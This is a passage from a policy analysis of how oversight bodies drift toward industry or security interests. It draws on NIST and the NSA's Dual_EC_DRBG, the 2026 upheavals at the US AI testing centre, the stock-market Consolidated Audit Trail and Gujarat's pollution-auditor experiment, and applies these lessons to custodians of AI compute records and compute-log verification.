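The claim that the NSA chose these particular points so that it would know d is an inference. Felten considered it "highly likely". Lipner wrote that, to his knowledge, the allegations had not been confirmed. Examining the points cannot settle the matter, because honestly chosen points would look the same. Felten also believed that NIST had acted in good faith and had not knowingly allowed a trapdoor.

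The reviewers had incomplete evidence, partly because of the NSA. NIST could not release its correspondence with the NSA until the NSA had reviewed it, and the NSA sent nobody to the reviewers' main meeting. Felten submitted his assessment while some documents were still under legal review. A custodian's charter could avoid part of this problem by requiring the custodian to keep a record of every contact with an agency and naming an outside body that may read the record without the agency's consent.

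Under the four-part test, the case for drift is that NIST, whose task was to recommend secure methods, recommended one that failed a basic statistical test because another agency wanted to keep it. That case holds with or without the trapdoor. If the NSA knew d, it gained access to the secrets of anyone who used the default points. The NSA influenced NIST through NIST's reliance on its expertise, reinforced by NIST's duty to consult it. Capture seems the best explanation, given the leaked programme and the NSA's resistance to the fix, but the evidence of intent is circumstantial.

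NIST would have made a mistake even if the NSA had been honest, because NIST's standards are useful only if people trust them, and many cryptographers avoided the algorithm when they could not rule out a trapdoor. There is a similar doubt about 15 elliptic curves that NIST recommends for digital signatures. The NSA supplied the starting values from which a public procedure generated the curves. No known attack exploits them, but Felten noted that NIST could easily have prevented suspicion by choosing the values itself.

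### The case for experts of one's own

The panel recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers and make more use of outside ones, so that it could assess the NSA's advice and "reject it when warranted". It did not advise NIST to stop talking to the NSA, but it urged NIST's management to seek changes to the consultation requirement wherever this interfered with independent work. Cerf wrote that the NSA must have no veto of any kind over NIST. By the time of the review, NIST had hired an elliptic-curve expert and begun to require that everything the NSA contributed be acknowledged in its standards.

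NIST had a good reason to stay in contact with the NSA. In the 1970s the NSA helped redesign part of the Data Encryption Standard, NIST's first encryption standard. Academic cryptographers found out much later that the change protected the standard against an attack they had not known about. The NSA also argued for a shorter key, which made the standard weaker. NIST therefore got both good and bad advice from the NSA on the same algorithm, and only cryptographers as skilled as the NSA's could have told which was which.

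Felten's other remedy, which needs less expertise, was to design standards that resist trapdoors. For example, NIST could have drawn new points at random in a public ceremony, or added a final step that irreversibly scrambled the output, so that nobody had to decide whether to trust the NSA.

Both remedies apply to compute records. Suppose an intelligence agency offers a custodian free software that replaces customers' names with codes. Without a cryptographer on staff, the custodian could not tell whether the agency could turn the codes back into names. The custodian would be safer generating the secret key itself, in front of witnesses, than trying to judge the agency's motives.

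### A testing centre that companies join voluntarily

NIST's second episode began in November 2023, when the Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute within it to assess AI risks. The institute hired from the industry it was meant to assess. Paul Christiano became its head of AI safety in April 2024, according to FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership*. He had previously run the OpenAI team that worked on making language models behave as intended.

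In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* lists among its new tasks making voluntary agreements with AI developers, leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, and looking for hidden weaknesses in foreign systems. Lutnick also expected the centre to work closely with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, so some cooperation with them has openly been part of its job since then.

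CAISI's name changed again in the autumn of 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

Because the testing agreements are voluntary, a company that dislikes the centre's findings can stop cooperating. Officials who want to keep their access therefore have a reason to be tactful, as METR did in the company reviews described in the previous section. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, objected that the renamed centre was to be "industry's primary point of contact", whereas its predecessor had also worked with academics and civil society. She added that those groups had struggled to be heard even before the change. Her evidence concerns who gets a hearing at the centre, and there is no publicly known case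 of a company changing one of the centre's findings.

The centre is also very small for its task. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. The centre's annual budget would cover roughly five hours of Anthropic's compute bill, mentioned in the previous section, which works out at about $49 million a day. The centre could not repeat a company's large experiments to check them, and must rely on the access that companies choose to give.

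OpenAI has lobbied on the centre's behalf. It told administration officials that preserving the centre's power was important, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, and AP reports that it asked policymakers to give the centre more money. OpenAI may value competent testing, and it may also prefer a civilian centre that cannot penalise it to security officials who could delay a product. The government did this in June, when it blocked Anthropic's most advanced models for nearly three weeks on national security grounds. Either motive would lead OpenAI to lobby in the same way, so its support is poor evidence of whether the centre is independent or captured.

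### Two directors gone by July

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director in April 2026 and left within a week. The White House asked him to resign after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited by MeriTalk. Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time, and some officials thought this explained the decision.

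His replacement, Chris Fall, came from government and defence. He had held several posts at the Office of Naval Research, the Navy's science funder, and then worked at the Energy Department (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). He had also spent three years as a vice president of MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government. Fall resigned in July after about three months. A Commerce Department official said his appointment had been interim from the outset, and the administration did not say why he left. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the centre still had none in November.

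Nothing on the public record suggests that Fall used the post to serve his former employers. His career in defence research is a reason to ask about security drift, but not evidence of it. Burns's past at Anthropic was a similar reason to ask about industry drift, and a rule barring him from evaluating Anthropic's models for a year or two could have dealt with that concern. Instead, the White House reportedly removed him because of his connection to Anthropic, with which it was in conflict. Whatever the intention, the next director had reason to think that keeping the job depended on the administration's disputes.

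The removal also makes it harder to follow the panel's 2014 advice that NIST employ people who know as much as the agency advising it. In AI, many of those people have worked at one of a few companies. If having worked there can end an appointment within days, experts will be slower to apply, and the centre will rely more on the companies or the security agencies for technical judgement.

### The centre stops publishing

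In June 2026 Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It put the Treasury, the NSA's director and the Homeland Security Department's cybersecurity agency in charge of new arrangements for the most capable models. Their tasks included developing a "classified benchmarking process" to measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The order required them to consult NIST but did not make it a co-lead. Participation is voluntary for the companies.

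While agencies carried out the order, administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of AI models, though it went on testing models internally. People familiar with the matter told Hindustan Times that one of these officials was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who advises the president on cybersecurity policy. The White House had already made the centre take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. A national security memorandum's section on AI threats named security officials but not the centre.

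In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, an initiative to coordinate how federal agencies report software vulnerabilities. The Commerce Department took part, but NDTV noted that the centre, whose work includes assessing cybersecurity risks from AI, did not. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre's reports had stopped.

In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by the news site The Information. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office. In about April, the month Burns lost his job, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. On 8 November two former government officials told AP that the centre's officials had recently been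 asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions.

This account relies on unnamed sources for much of what it describes, including the halt in publication and the new reporting line, but not for the executive order or the changes of director.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a separate body, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who heads the US intelligence community, which includes the NSA. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and to his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

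The Super Intelligence Task Force has no known authority over CAISSI, although an intelligence chief, Clayton, leads it. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the task force as a body that coordinates agencies and must write a report within 120 days. The three CAISSI officials were to answer to Kratsios and Cairncross, not to Clayton.

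The force's recommendations may matter more than its present powers. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the charter proposes examining whether AI companies should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. If Congress created such a duty, it would have to decide which agency receives the reports. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the charter also allows the force's work to be extended or moved elsewhere.

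### Political direction without proof of intelligence access

The first question of the four-part test is hard to answer here. CAISI's mandate comes mostly from an announcement by the commerce secretary, and the administration can change it with another. The tasks Lutnick set in 2025 included carrying out evaluations, but nothing published required the centre to release them. The halt broke with the centre's practice and with outsiders' expectations, but it is harder to say whether it broke with the mandate.

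White House officials gained control over what the public learns. Security agencies gained the lead on testing for cyber capabilities, though through a signed order rather than any action by the centre. AI companies may also have benefited, because unfavourable findings about them could go unpublished. Critics told AP that the new arrangement could lead the centre to alter or mute its findings in deference to the industry. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, had warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of new models. Still, there is no public evidence that companies asked for findings to be withheld, and OpenAI wanted a stronger centre.

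The White House exerted influence through dismissal, instructions and an informal reporting line, all unusually visible for a case of this kind. Presidents are entitled to direct the departments under them, so most of this is political direction. It would count as capture only if the White House had acted for a group with an interest in the result. Security drift would require different evidence, such as proof that the centre gave an intelligence agency more of a developer's confidential test results than the law and the developer's agreement allowed. No such transfer is publicly known.

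Political direction can still make a transfer easier. Staff who report informally to the White House may get a telephone request for a company's data that leaves no record. Jon Michaels described similar informal cooperation between businesses and the intelligence agencies after 2001. The June order also shows that security agencies do not always need to capture a civilian body, because the president can give them its work. A rule barring a custodian from sharing compute records would offer no protection if companies also had to send copies straight to the NSA.

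### Whether closeness to the White House could help

Some people told AP that moving the centre closer to Trump could bring it more prominence and perhaps more funding. The argument has some force, because an independent body does little to protect the public if nobody consults it, and in the summer of 2026 the centre had little money, no permanent director and no part in Gold Eagle. A White House official also told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed why the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes AI decisions.

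The money had not arrived by November, when AP still gave the budget as $10 million, some seven months after Lutnick reportedly brought in Kratsios and Cairncross. This is weak evidence, since federal budgets move slowly. A larger problem is that the centre can lose support that depends on the president's favour when it publishes something unwelcome. Prominence inside the White House also does little for outsiders if the centre's findings stay there. The exchange would be even worse for a compute-data custodian, because its purpose is to give people outside the government and the companies figures they can trust.

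### Proposals to write the centre into law

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has called for a statute making the centre a permanent unit of NIST. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, also calls for Congress to authorise the centre. The institute wants the centre to carry out the administration's AI priorities and wants its mission protected from political turnover. These aims may conflict, because a centre built around one president's priorities would be an obvious target for the next. Congress is not known to have passed any such law by December 2026.

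A statute that only made the centre permanent would have prevented few of the events of 2026. The White House could still have forced out Burns unless the law protected the director from removal without cause. Cairncross could still have stopped the reports unless the law required the centre to publish them, perhaps with a narrow exception for dangerous technical details. If the law had named the official to whom the centre reports, the new arrangement would at least have openly violated it. The consultation clauses also deserve close reading, since NIST was already a permanent agency when it deferred to the NSA on Dual_EC_DRBG.

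Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has called for an independent, industry-led body outside government to oversee the most advanced AI, NDTV reports. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms police themselves. The White House could not dismiss the head of such a body as easily as it dismissed Burns, but the companies the body supervised would have a large say in choosing that person.

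## The US stock-trading audit trail governed by the exchanges that report to it

The Consolidated Audit Trail, or CAT, is a database of orders to buy and sell shares and stock options in the United States. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, ordered the exchanges to create it. The exchanges own and govern it, and must also report their own activity to it. A compute ledger run by AI companies would have much the same structure, because a regulator would order a central record of private activity and the industry it covers would build it.

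### From the flash crash to a single record

In May 2010 US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within the same afternoon. This "flash crash" erased nearly $1 trillion of market value in minutes, as Judge Brasher (2025) recounts in *American Securities Association v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*. To reconstruct such an event, regulators had to combine separate audit trails from different markets, which was slow and prone to error, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). They could also ask brokers for data, but the standard request covered only completed trades. This was a serious gap because some manipulation relies on orders that never become trades, such as "spoofing", in which a trader places orders and then cancels them to mislead others about demand.

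In 2012 the SEC adopted Rule 613, which required the exchanges to design a single audit trail. The trail records each order from when a broker receives it, through any routing to other firms, to its execution, change or cancellation. Every firm that handles the order reports its part, and the system links the reports. A code for each customer lets regulators follow that customer's trading across brokers.

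When one firm passes an order to another, both report it, so a missing or false entry can show up as a mismatch between their reports. Only the AI company would report to the compute log that Dean and Larsen propose. A cloud provider's billing records could provide a second record for rented chips, but not for chips the company owns.

Stock orders are also easier to describe than AI research. A trader either cancelled an order or didn't, but people can disagree in good faith about whether a project makes models more capable. The CAT's history is therefore better evidence of how an industry runs a ledger than of how it would classify disputed entries.

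### One vote for each exchange

US exchanges are "self-regulatory organisations", meaning they police their own members under the SEC's supervision. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that oversees brokerage firms, has the same status. The exchanges and FINRA own equal shares of the company behind the CAT, and each has one vote on its operating committee.

Most exchanges belong to larger groups. In April 2026 the committee had 27 members. Cboe and Nasdaq owned six each, the New York Stock Exchange's group owned five, and MIAX owned four. Together, these four groups had 21 votes, three more than the two-thirds majority that the most important decisions require. FINRA, with one vote, complained that the groups could impose costs on everyone else.

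Brokers must also report to the CAT, but they have no vote on its operating committee. They sit on an advisory committee that may attend meetings and offer opinions, but the exchanges can vote to meet without it and can withhold confidential information. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, told the SEC that the operating committee had "completely ignored" the advisers' recommendations. The SEC has asked whether giving the advisers more power would create a conflict of interest, since they represent firms that the exchanges regulate. The exchanges also have a conflict, because the CAT records their own activity.

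The committee's first contractor was Thesys Technologies, a trading-technology company. In 2019, with the project badly late, the exchanges replaced it with FINRA CAT, a subsidiary of FINRA. FINRA already ran an older audit trail, which was a practical reason for the choice. But FINRA is now one of the CAT's owners, a user of its data and the parent of its main supplier. No evidence has emerged that FINRA abused this position, and the exchanges say FINRA CAT may not bill them for repairing its late work on the customer database. A compute-data custodian that bought its software from one of the AI companies would have a similar conflict of interest and would need at least the same billing protection.

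### Late, over budget and paid for by someone else

The exchanges were supposed to start reporting in November 2017. They asked for more time, which the SEC did not grant, and began a year late with some functions missing. The exchanges were funding the project with interest-free loans and expected to recover part of the money from brokers. In 2020 the SEC changed the plan so that they would lose a quarter of that recovery if they missed a deadline by less than 90 days, and all of it after 270 days.

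The exchanges met the first three deadlines but finished the last stage on 15 July 2024, more than 18 months late. According to the SEC's *Notice of a Request for Exemption from Certain Provisions* (2026), they spent $490 million during that stage and stood to lose about $327 million that they could otherwise have collected from brokers. In August 2026 they asked permission to collect $261 million of it.

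The exchanges blame the delay on technical defects in a separate database of customer and account information, which accounted for about a fifth of the spending. The main trading database was working throughout, and in 2022 the SEC used it to uncover a scheme that had made at least $47 million in illegal profits. The exchanges therefore call the penalty "grossly disproportionate". They have a point, especially as the SEC has since let them delete most of the customer data that the delayed database was built to hold. But the exchanges proposed some of the earlier deadlines themselves and missed those too.

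Before 2020, the exchanges could postpone spending by being late, and they lost little by doing so. That gave them a motive to delay, but there is no proof that they delayed on purpose. After delay became expensive, they met three deadlines in a row, though they had also changed contractors by then.

The exchanges are harder to blame for the cost overrun. In 2016 the SEC estimated that the CAT would cost at most $65 million to build and $55 million a year to run. By the end of 2022 the exchanges had spent $518 million on building it, and their first budget for 2025 included $248 million in running costs. But trading had also grown far beyond the forecasts. The plan allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year, and in 2024 the CAT took in 154 trillion events.

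The allocation of these costs is the strongest evidence of industry drift. In 2023 the SEC approved a formula that charged a third of the cost of each trade to the buyer's broker, a third to the seller's broker and a third to the exchange. The exchanges could then ask to pass their own third on to brokers. If that had been allowed, brokers would have paid the whole budget, which the exchanges would still have set without giving them a vote.

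Citadel Securities and the American Securities Association, a trade group for financial firms, challenged the order in court. The exchanges and the SEC replied that the SEC would review any attempt to pass on the costs. They also argued that the exchanges had been careful with money when they paid for everything and would still be careful when paying a third. In July 2025 the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit struck down the order because the SEC had not justified the change or updated its estimates of costs and benefits. Brasher pointed out that the exchanges' share gives them no reason to be careful if they can pass it on. New fees also take effect as soon as an exchange files them, and nobody can challenge in court an SEC decision to let one stand. The court did not decide whether the CAT itself was lawful, and it acknowledged that only FINRA had so far asked to pass on its full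 share.

The ruling left the CAT without an approved source of income. CAT LLC's *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2025) assumed no revenue and showed a $119 million reserve running out by the end of September 2026. In March 2026 the SEC approved a new version of the formula. It keeps the three equal shares, bars the exchanges from passing on their share through a new fee, and stops brokers from being billed after March 2028. Citadel and the trade group sued again.

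Under the four-part test, the missed deadlines are a departure from the mandate, but it is unclear whether the exchanges gained from them overall. The exchanges would have gained from the 2023 fee order, and their control of the committee helped them propose it, but they did so openly, the SEC approved it, and a court overturned it. The case therefore looks like limited drift over money, with the regulator's consent. Nothing in the public dispute shows that the exchanges falsified or hid records, which would be a much worse failure in a custodian. The SEC's direct access to the data probably helps, because the exchanges do not control what the regulator sees after the reports are submitted.

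### The complaint that the SEC is watching investors

Other critics have nearly the opposite objection, that the CAT gives the government too much information. The New Civil Liberties Alliance (NCLA 2025) argues that Congress never authorised the database. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Victory for liberty* calls it one of the most intrusive surveillance programmes in the financial sector. In a separate case in Texas, *Davidson v. Atkins*, investors are challenging the SEC's authority to require the CAT at all. The court paused the case while the SEC reconsidered the system, and in February 2026 it extended the pause to July.

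The original plan called for a great deal of personal information, including social security numbers. The SEC gave this up in stages:

- In 2020 it let the exchanges leave out individuals' social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers.
- In February 2025 it did the same for the names, addresses and birth years of Americans.
- In January 2026 it made these exemptions permanent, extended them to foreigners and companies, and let the exchanges delete the customer details they already held.

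Regulators can still use the customer code to follow one person's trading, but they have to ask a broker for the name. This is close to the arrangement suggested earlier for compute auditors, who could check most records without knowing who the customers are. Such codes would protect the largest users of compute less well, because very few customers rent tens of thousands of AI chips and an agency could often guess who was behind a code.

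The surveillance complaint does not fit the definition of security drift. Rule 613 was meant to give the SEC these records, and it limits their use to regulatory work under the securities laws. The critics mainly object to the mandate itself, whether or not anyone has exceeded it. A compute-data custodian could face the same objection even if it never improperly shared data with an intelligence agency.

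Some of the critics also have a financial interest. The American Securities Association's *ASA Applauds Unanimous 11th Circuit Court of Appeals Ruling* (2025) combines the complaint about fees with one about investors' personal data. Brokers may care about their customers' privacy, but they also save money when the CAT collects less. AI companies would probably make similar arguments, and the question would then be whether removing a field protects a customer or conceals what the company did. Removing personal details from the CAT mostly protects customers without concealing what brokers did, because the brokers' handling of orders is still on record.

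In June 2026 a comment letter from SIFMA (2026), the main trade association for brokers, urged the SEC to run the CAT directly and pay for it from its own budget. SEC chairman Paul Atkins endorsed much of this in August. In a letter reproduced in Atkins (2026), *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*, he told the operating committee that the transition would probably last until late 2027. On 20 November the SEC (2026) formally proposed to repeal Rule 613 and have exchanges and brokers report to it or to a body it designates, with funding from Congress.

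The proposal would end the exchanges' control of the budget and relieve brokers of the fees. It would also give the whole ledger to a government agency, which is odd given how many people attacked the system as government surveillance. The removal of names makes this easier to accept. Giving a compute ledger to a government agency would be more dangerous, because it could contain unreleased research as well as customers' activity.

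### Why the SEC could not give outsiders a vote

An obvious remedy for the exchanges' control would be to add brokers and investors to the operating committee. The SEC tried to make the same change to the committees that run the public feeds of share prices, and lost in court.

Exchanges controlled those committees while selling faster and more detailed feeds of their own, so they had a reason not to improve the public feeds. In 2020 the SEC ordered a new plan that would give a third of the votes to outsiders, such as investors, brokers and data vendors. Exchanges under common ownership would share one vote, or two if they handled more than 15% of trading. The administrator would have to be independent of any company selling its own market data.

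The Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit ruled in July 2022 that the outsiders could not have votes. Judge Henderson (2022), in *The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, noted that the law lets the SEC require self-regulatory organisations "to act jointly". The court reasoned that by naming these organisations, Congress had implied that others could not share their power, and that it had provided for outsiders to serve as advisers instead. The SEC argued that the law's silence on outsiders allowed it to include them as a minority. The court found that reading unreasonable and struck down the whole plan, because the rest could not stand without the rejected part.

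The court did not object to the other two changes. The exchanges called the fear that an administrator would misuse confidential data "purely theoretical", but Henderson accepted that a plausible conflict of interest was enough. For anyone designing a custodian, this means a regulator can bar an operator with a conflict of interest before any misuse occurs.

A later plan for the price feeds, approved in 2024, adopted grouped voting. In April 2026 the CAT still had one vote per exchange, which gave its four large groups 21 of 27 votes. Under grouped voting, they would have had 4 of 10, or at most 8 of 14 if each group had earned a second vote.

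The 2022 ruling interprets one securities statute, and Congress could pass a law giving outsiders votes in governing a compute-data custodian. But an agency might instead set up a custodian under existing powers, let the companies run it at first, and later discover that it has no authority to give anyone else a vote.

### Hassabis's FINRA for frontier AI

Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026) set out the details of his proposed FINRA-like standards body. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, and industry would provide most of its funding. Companies would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, models would have to pass them to be sold in the US market. The companies would help develop the first tests, but the body should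 eventually write its own and keep them secret. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis hoped to have the body running before the end of the year.

Hassabis is right that testing needs more money and expertise than the government's own centre had in 2026, but FINRA may be a misleading model. It oversees thousands of brokerage firms, so no single firm is likely to dominate it, whereas only a handful of companies build frontier models. If those companies held most of the board's seats, it would look more like the CAT's operating committee, where four groups can outvote everyone else. Hassabis does not specify the most important detail, how many votes the independent members would have.

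He also leaves open which federal agency would oversee the body and what it could do if the companies stalled. The SEC had legal authority over the exchanges from the start and still needed financial penalties to get the CAT finished, 12 years after Rule 613. A voluntary testing scheme is much simpler to start than a database of every stock order, but its overseer would have less leverage over the companies.

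The exchanges running the CAT had too little reason to limit costs that brokers would pay. AI companies that both funded the standards body and controlled its budget would instead have a reason to keep it small, and they could do so without interfering in any test.

Hassabis's plan is mainly about testing models and does not include a compute ledger. But he suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the risks became serious enough. The body would need something like VCAD to know whether the companies were complying, and its board would then oversee records of its own members' conduct.

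Amodei prefers a federal agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power from its first day to block a model's release, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). Such an agency would avoid a board of rival companies, but it would be more exposed to the kind of White House pressure that NIST's testing centre experienced. The SEC now favours direct federal control of the stock-trading audit trail, after leaving it to the exchanges for 14 years.

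## Pollution auditors in Gujarat and the experiment that changed who paid them

Under VCAD, an AI company might choose and pay the auditor that checks its records. From 1996, polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat also chose and paid their own auditors. In 2009 four economists began a randomised experiment there to test whether auditors would report more honestly if someone else chose and paid them.

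### Plants that chose their own auditors

In 1995 farmers sued the Gujarat government for letting factories discharge waste into an irrigation canal. The state's High Court responded by requiring highly polluting plants to submit private audits, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) from 3ie, a research funder that helped pay for the experiment. The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulated about 20,000 plants and had too few staff to inspect them all.

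Each plant hired an auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in its water and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the board. The board recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, a form of the compulsory rotation that three former SEC chairmen had unsuccessfully recommended for American company auditors. Rotation did little good in Gujarat, perhaps because a plant that had to change auditors could pick another lenient one.

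Plants and auditors told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013) that an audit report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. The average price was about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors cannot have been taking all the measurements.

The board considered the reports useless and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Manufacturers asked the court to scrap the audits because the board never acted on them. In 2010 the court refused and told the board not to let the data "collect dust in the archives", according to a teaching case from Harvard Kennedy School (2016).

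### Readings just below the limit

The legal limit for particles in chimney gas was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 73% of plants were between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, and that only 7% were above it.

This bunching could occur without false reports. Plants might spend just enough on filters to pass, or regulators influenced by industry might have set the limit where most plants could meet it. To test these explanations, Duflo and her colleagues sent independent engineers to measure the same chimneys. The engineers found 19% of plants in the narrow band and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

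The engineers also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Writing down a figure just below the limit without testing didn't help a clean plant, but it saved the auditor the cost of the test. An underpaid compute auditor might similarly copy a company's own categories into the report without any pressure from the company.

### How the experiment worked

The experiment covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half the plants for a reformed audit system, which ran through 2009 and 2010.

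| | Old system (240 plants) | Reformed system (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool of money raised for the study |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in 2009; 35,000 to 52,500 in 2010, depending on accuracy |
| Independent re-measurement | One round near the end, for research only | A random 20% of readings, throughout |

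Engineering colleges carried out the re-measurements, or back-checks. These colleges audited a different class of plant, so they did not compete for the same clients. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. In 2010 the researchers used the back-checks to rank the auditors by accuracy. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

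### More honest reports, and cleaner plants at the dirty end

The reform cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors still placed 39% of plants just below the particle limit, although back-checks found only 14% there.

In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants in the reformed system, so the improvement is unlikely to have come from better firms joining the reform. It also suggests that incentives shaped the old reports more than a shared outlook with industry did, because the same firms could report honestly when the terms changed. The difference within firms is less certain after also adjusting for the plants' true emissions (p = 0.12).

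By the four-part test, this is an unusually clear case of industry drift. The auditors were supposed to measure pollution, but they reported false figures, which benefited polluting plants. The experiment also gives evidence about the route, because false reports fell sharply when the researchers changed who hired, paid and checked the auditors.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average.) Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, but the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that ran the study, reports a 28% cut in air and water pollutants, which makes the evidence for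 an effect on air pollution sound stronger than it was.

The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the reduction, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also enlarged the estimate, and capping the top 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings were genuine, since those plants had long records of violations.

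The board's penalties probably explain the pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% when a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, so plants just above the limit had little to fear from an honest report. Verified compute logs might also leave companies' research unchanged if the figures had no consequences. But heavier penalties would give a developer more to gain from a false entry, as in Laffont and Tirole's model, so a custodian would need stronger checks as the penalties grew.

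### Why nobody knows which part worked

The researchers changed everything at once because they had too few plants to test each part separately and because they expected the parts to depend on one another. If a plant can still choose its auditor, an auditor who fears back-checks also has a reason to seem lenient. If the fee is too low, a randomly assigned auditor may skip the tests. If the fee is higher but there are no back-checks, the auditor can keep the extra money.

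There are some clues about the effects of the reform's separate parts. When pay for accuracy began in 2010, reported pollution at the plants in the reformed system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. Nobody randomised the bonus, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the rise. The effect of higher pay alone is doubtful. Duflo and colleagues cite Di Tella and Schargrodsky's study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which higher wages reduced corruption only when audits were reasonably likely.

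The blogger gulzar05 (2015) doubted that a long, expensive trial was needed to show that independent auditors do better than auditors chosen by the firms they audit. He called the old system a disingenuous baseline and pointed out that some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small public works, such as school buildings. The direction of the result was predictable, but not its size. He also accepted that the study created the momentum to overcome resistance inside the board.

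### What Gujarat kept

The board's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks in 2012, but the High Court did not give the permission they needed until 2015. Since then, software has assigned the auditors, so neither the plants nor officials can choose them, according to J-PAL. The plants pay a fixed price.

The board had not introduced on-site back-checks by 2019, and its officials read the audit reports instead. Officials gave 3ie no reason, but 3ie suggests a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors. The experiment did not test random assignment and fixed fees without back-checks, so the 80% figure may not hold for the system Gujarat adopted. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered the reform but left their rules unchanged.

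In August 2025 the national government issued its own audit rules. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) requires auditors to be assigned at random, but it also lists audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company, among an auditor's tasks. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. If officials read that clause broadly, companies could go back to choosing their auditors. Hindustan Times' *Env ministry amends guidelines for industries to cut repeated renewals, compliance burden* reports that environmentalists fear private auditing could give industry free rein.

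Under the same rules, a government official's report prevails if it conflicts with the auditor's. A similar clause for compute records would let the government overrule an inconvenient finding, even if the custodian had chosen its auditors carefully.

### Back-checking a compute log

In Gujarat, an engineer could back-check an auditor's reading by sampling the same pipe ten days later. Back-checking a compute log requires evidence saved during the training run, because the chips are used for other work once the run ends.

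The working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes devices on the company's network that record evidence of what its chips ran. The company keeps the recordings, which contain trade secrets and customers' data. The auditor receives signed hashes, short codes that would no longer match if anyone altered the recordings. Later the auditor picks some recordings at random, and the company must load them into a secure computer that both sides trust. The computer reveals only an answer to the auditor, in a format agreed in advance.

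An auditor could use such recordings to check the hours and hardware in the log, and could rerun part of a job to see whether the result matches the recorded one. Rerunning looks feasible for a finished model answering requests. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* reports that only one type of operation prevented repeated runs from giving identical results. Rerunning a whole training run would take about as much computing as the original, so an auditor would have to rerun only short stretches.

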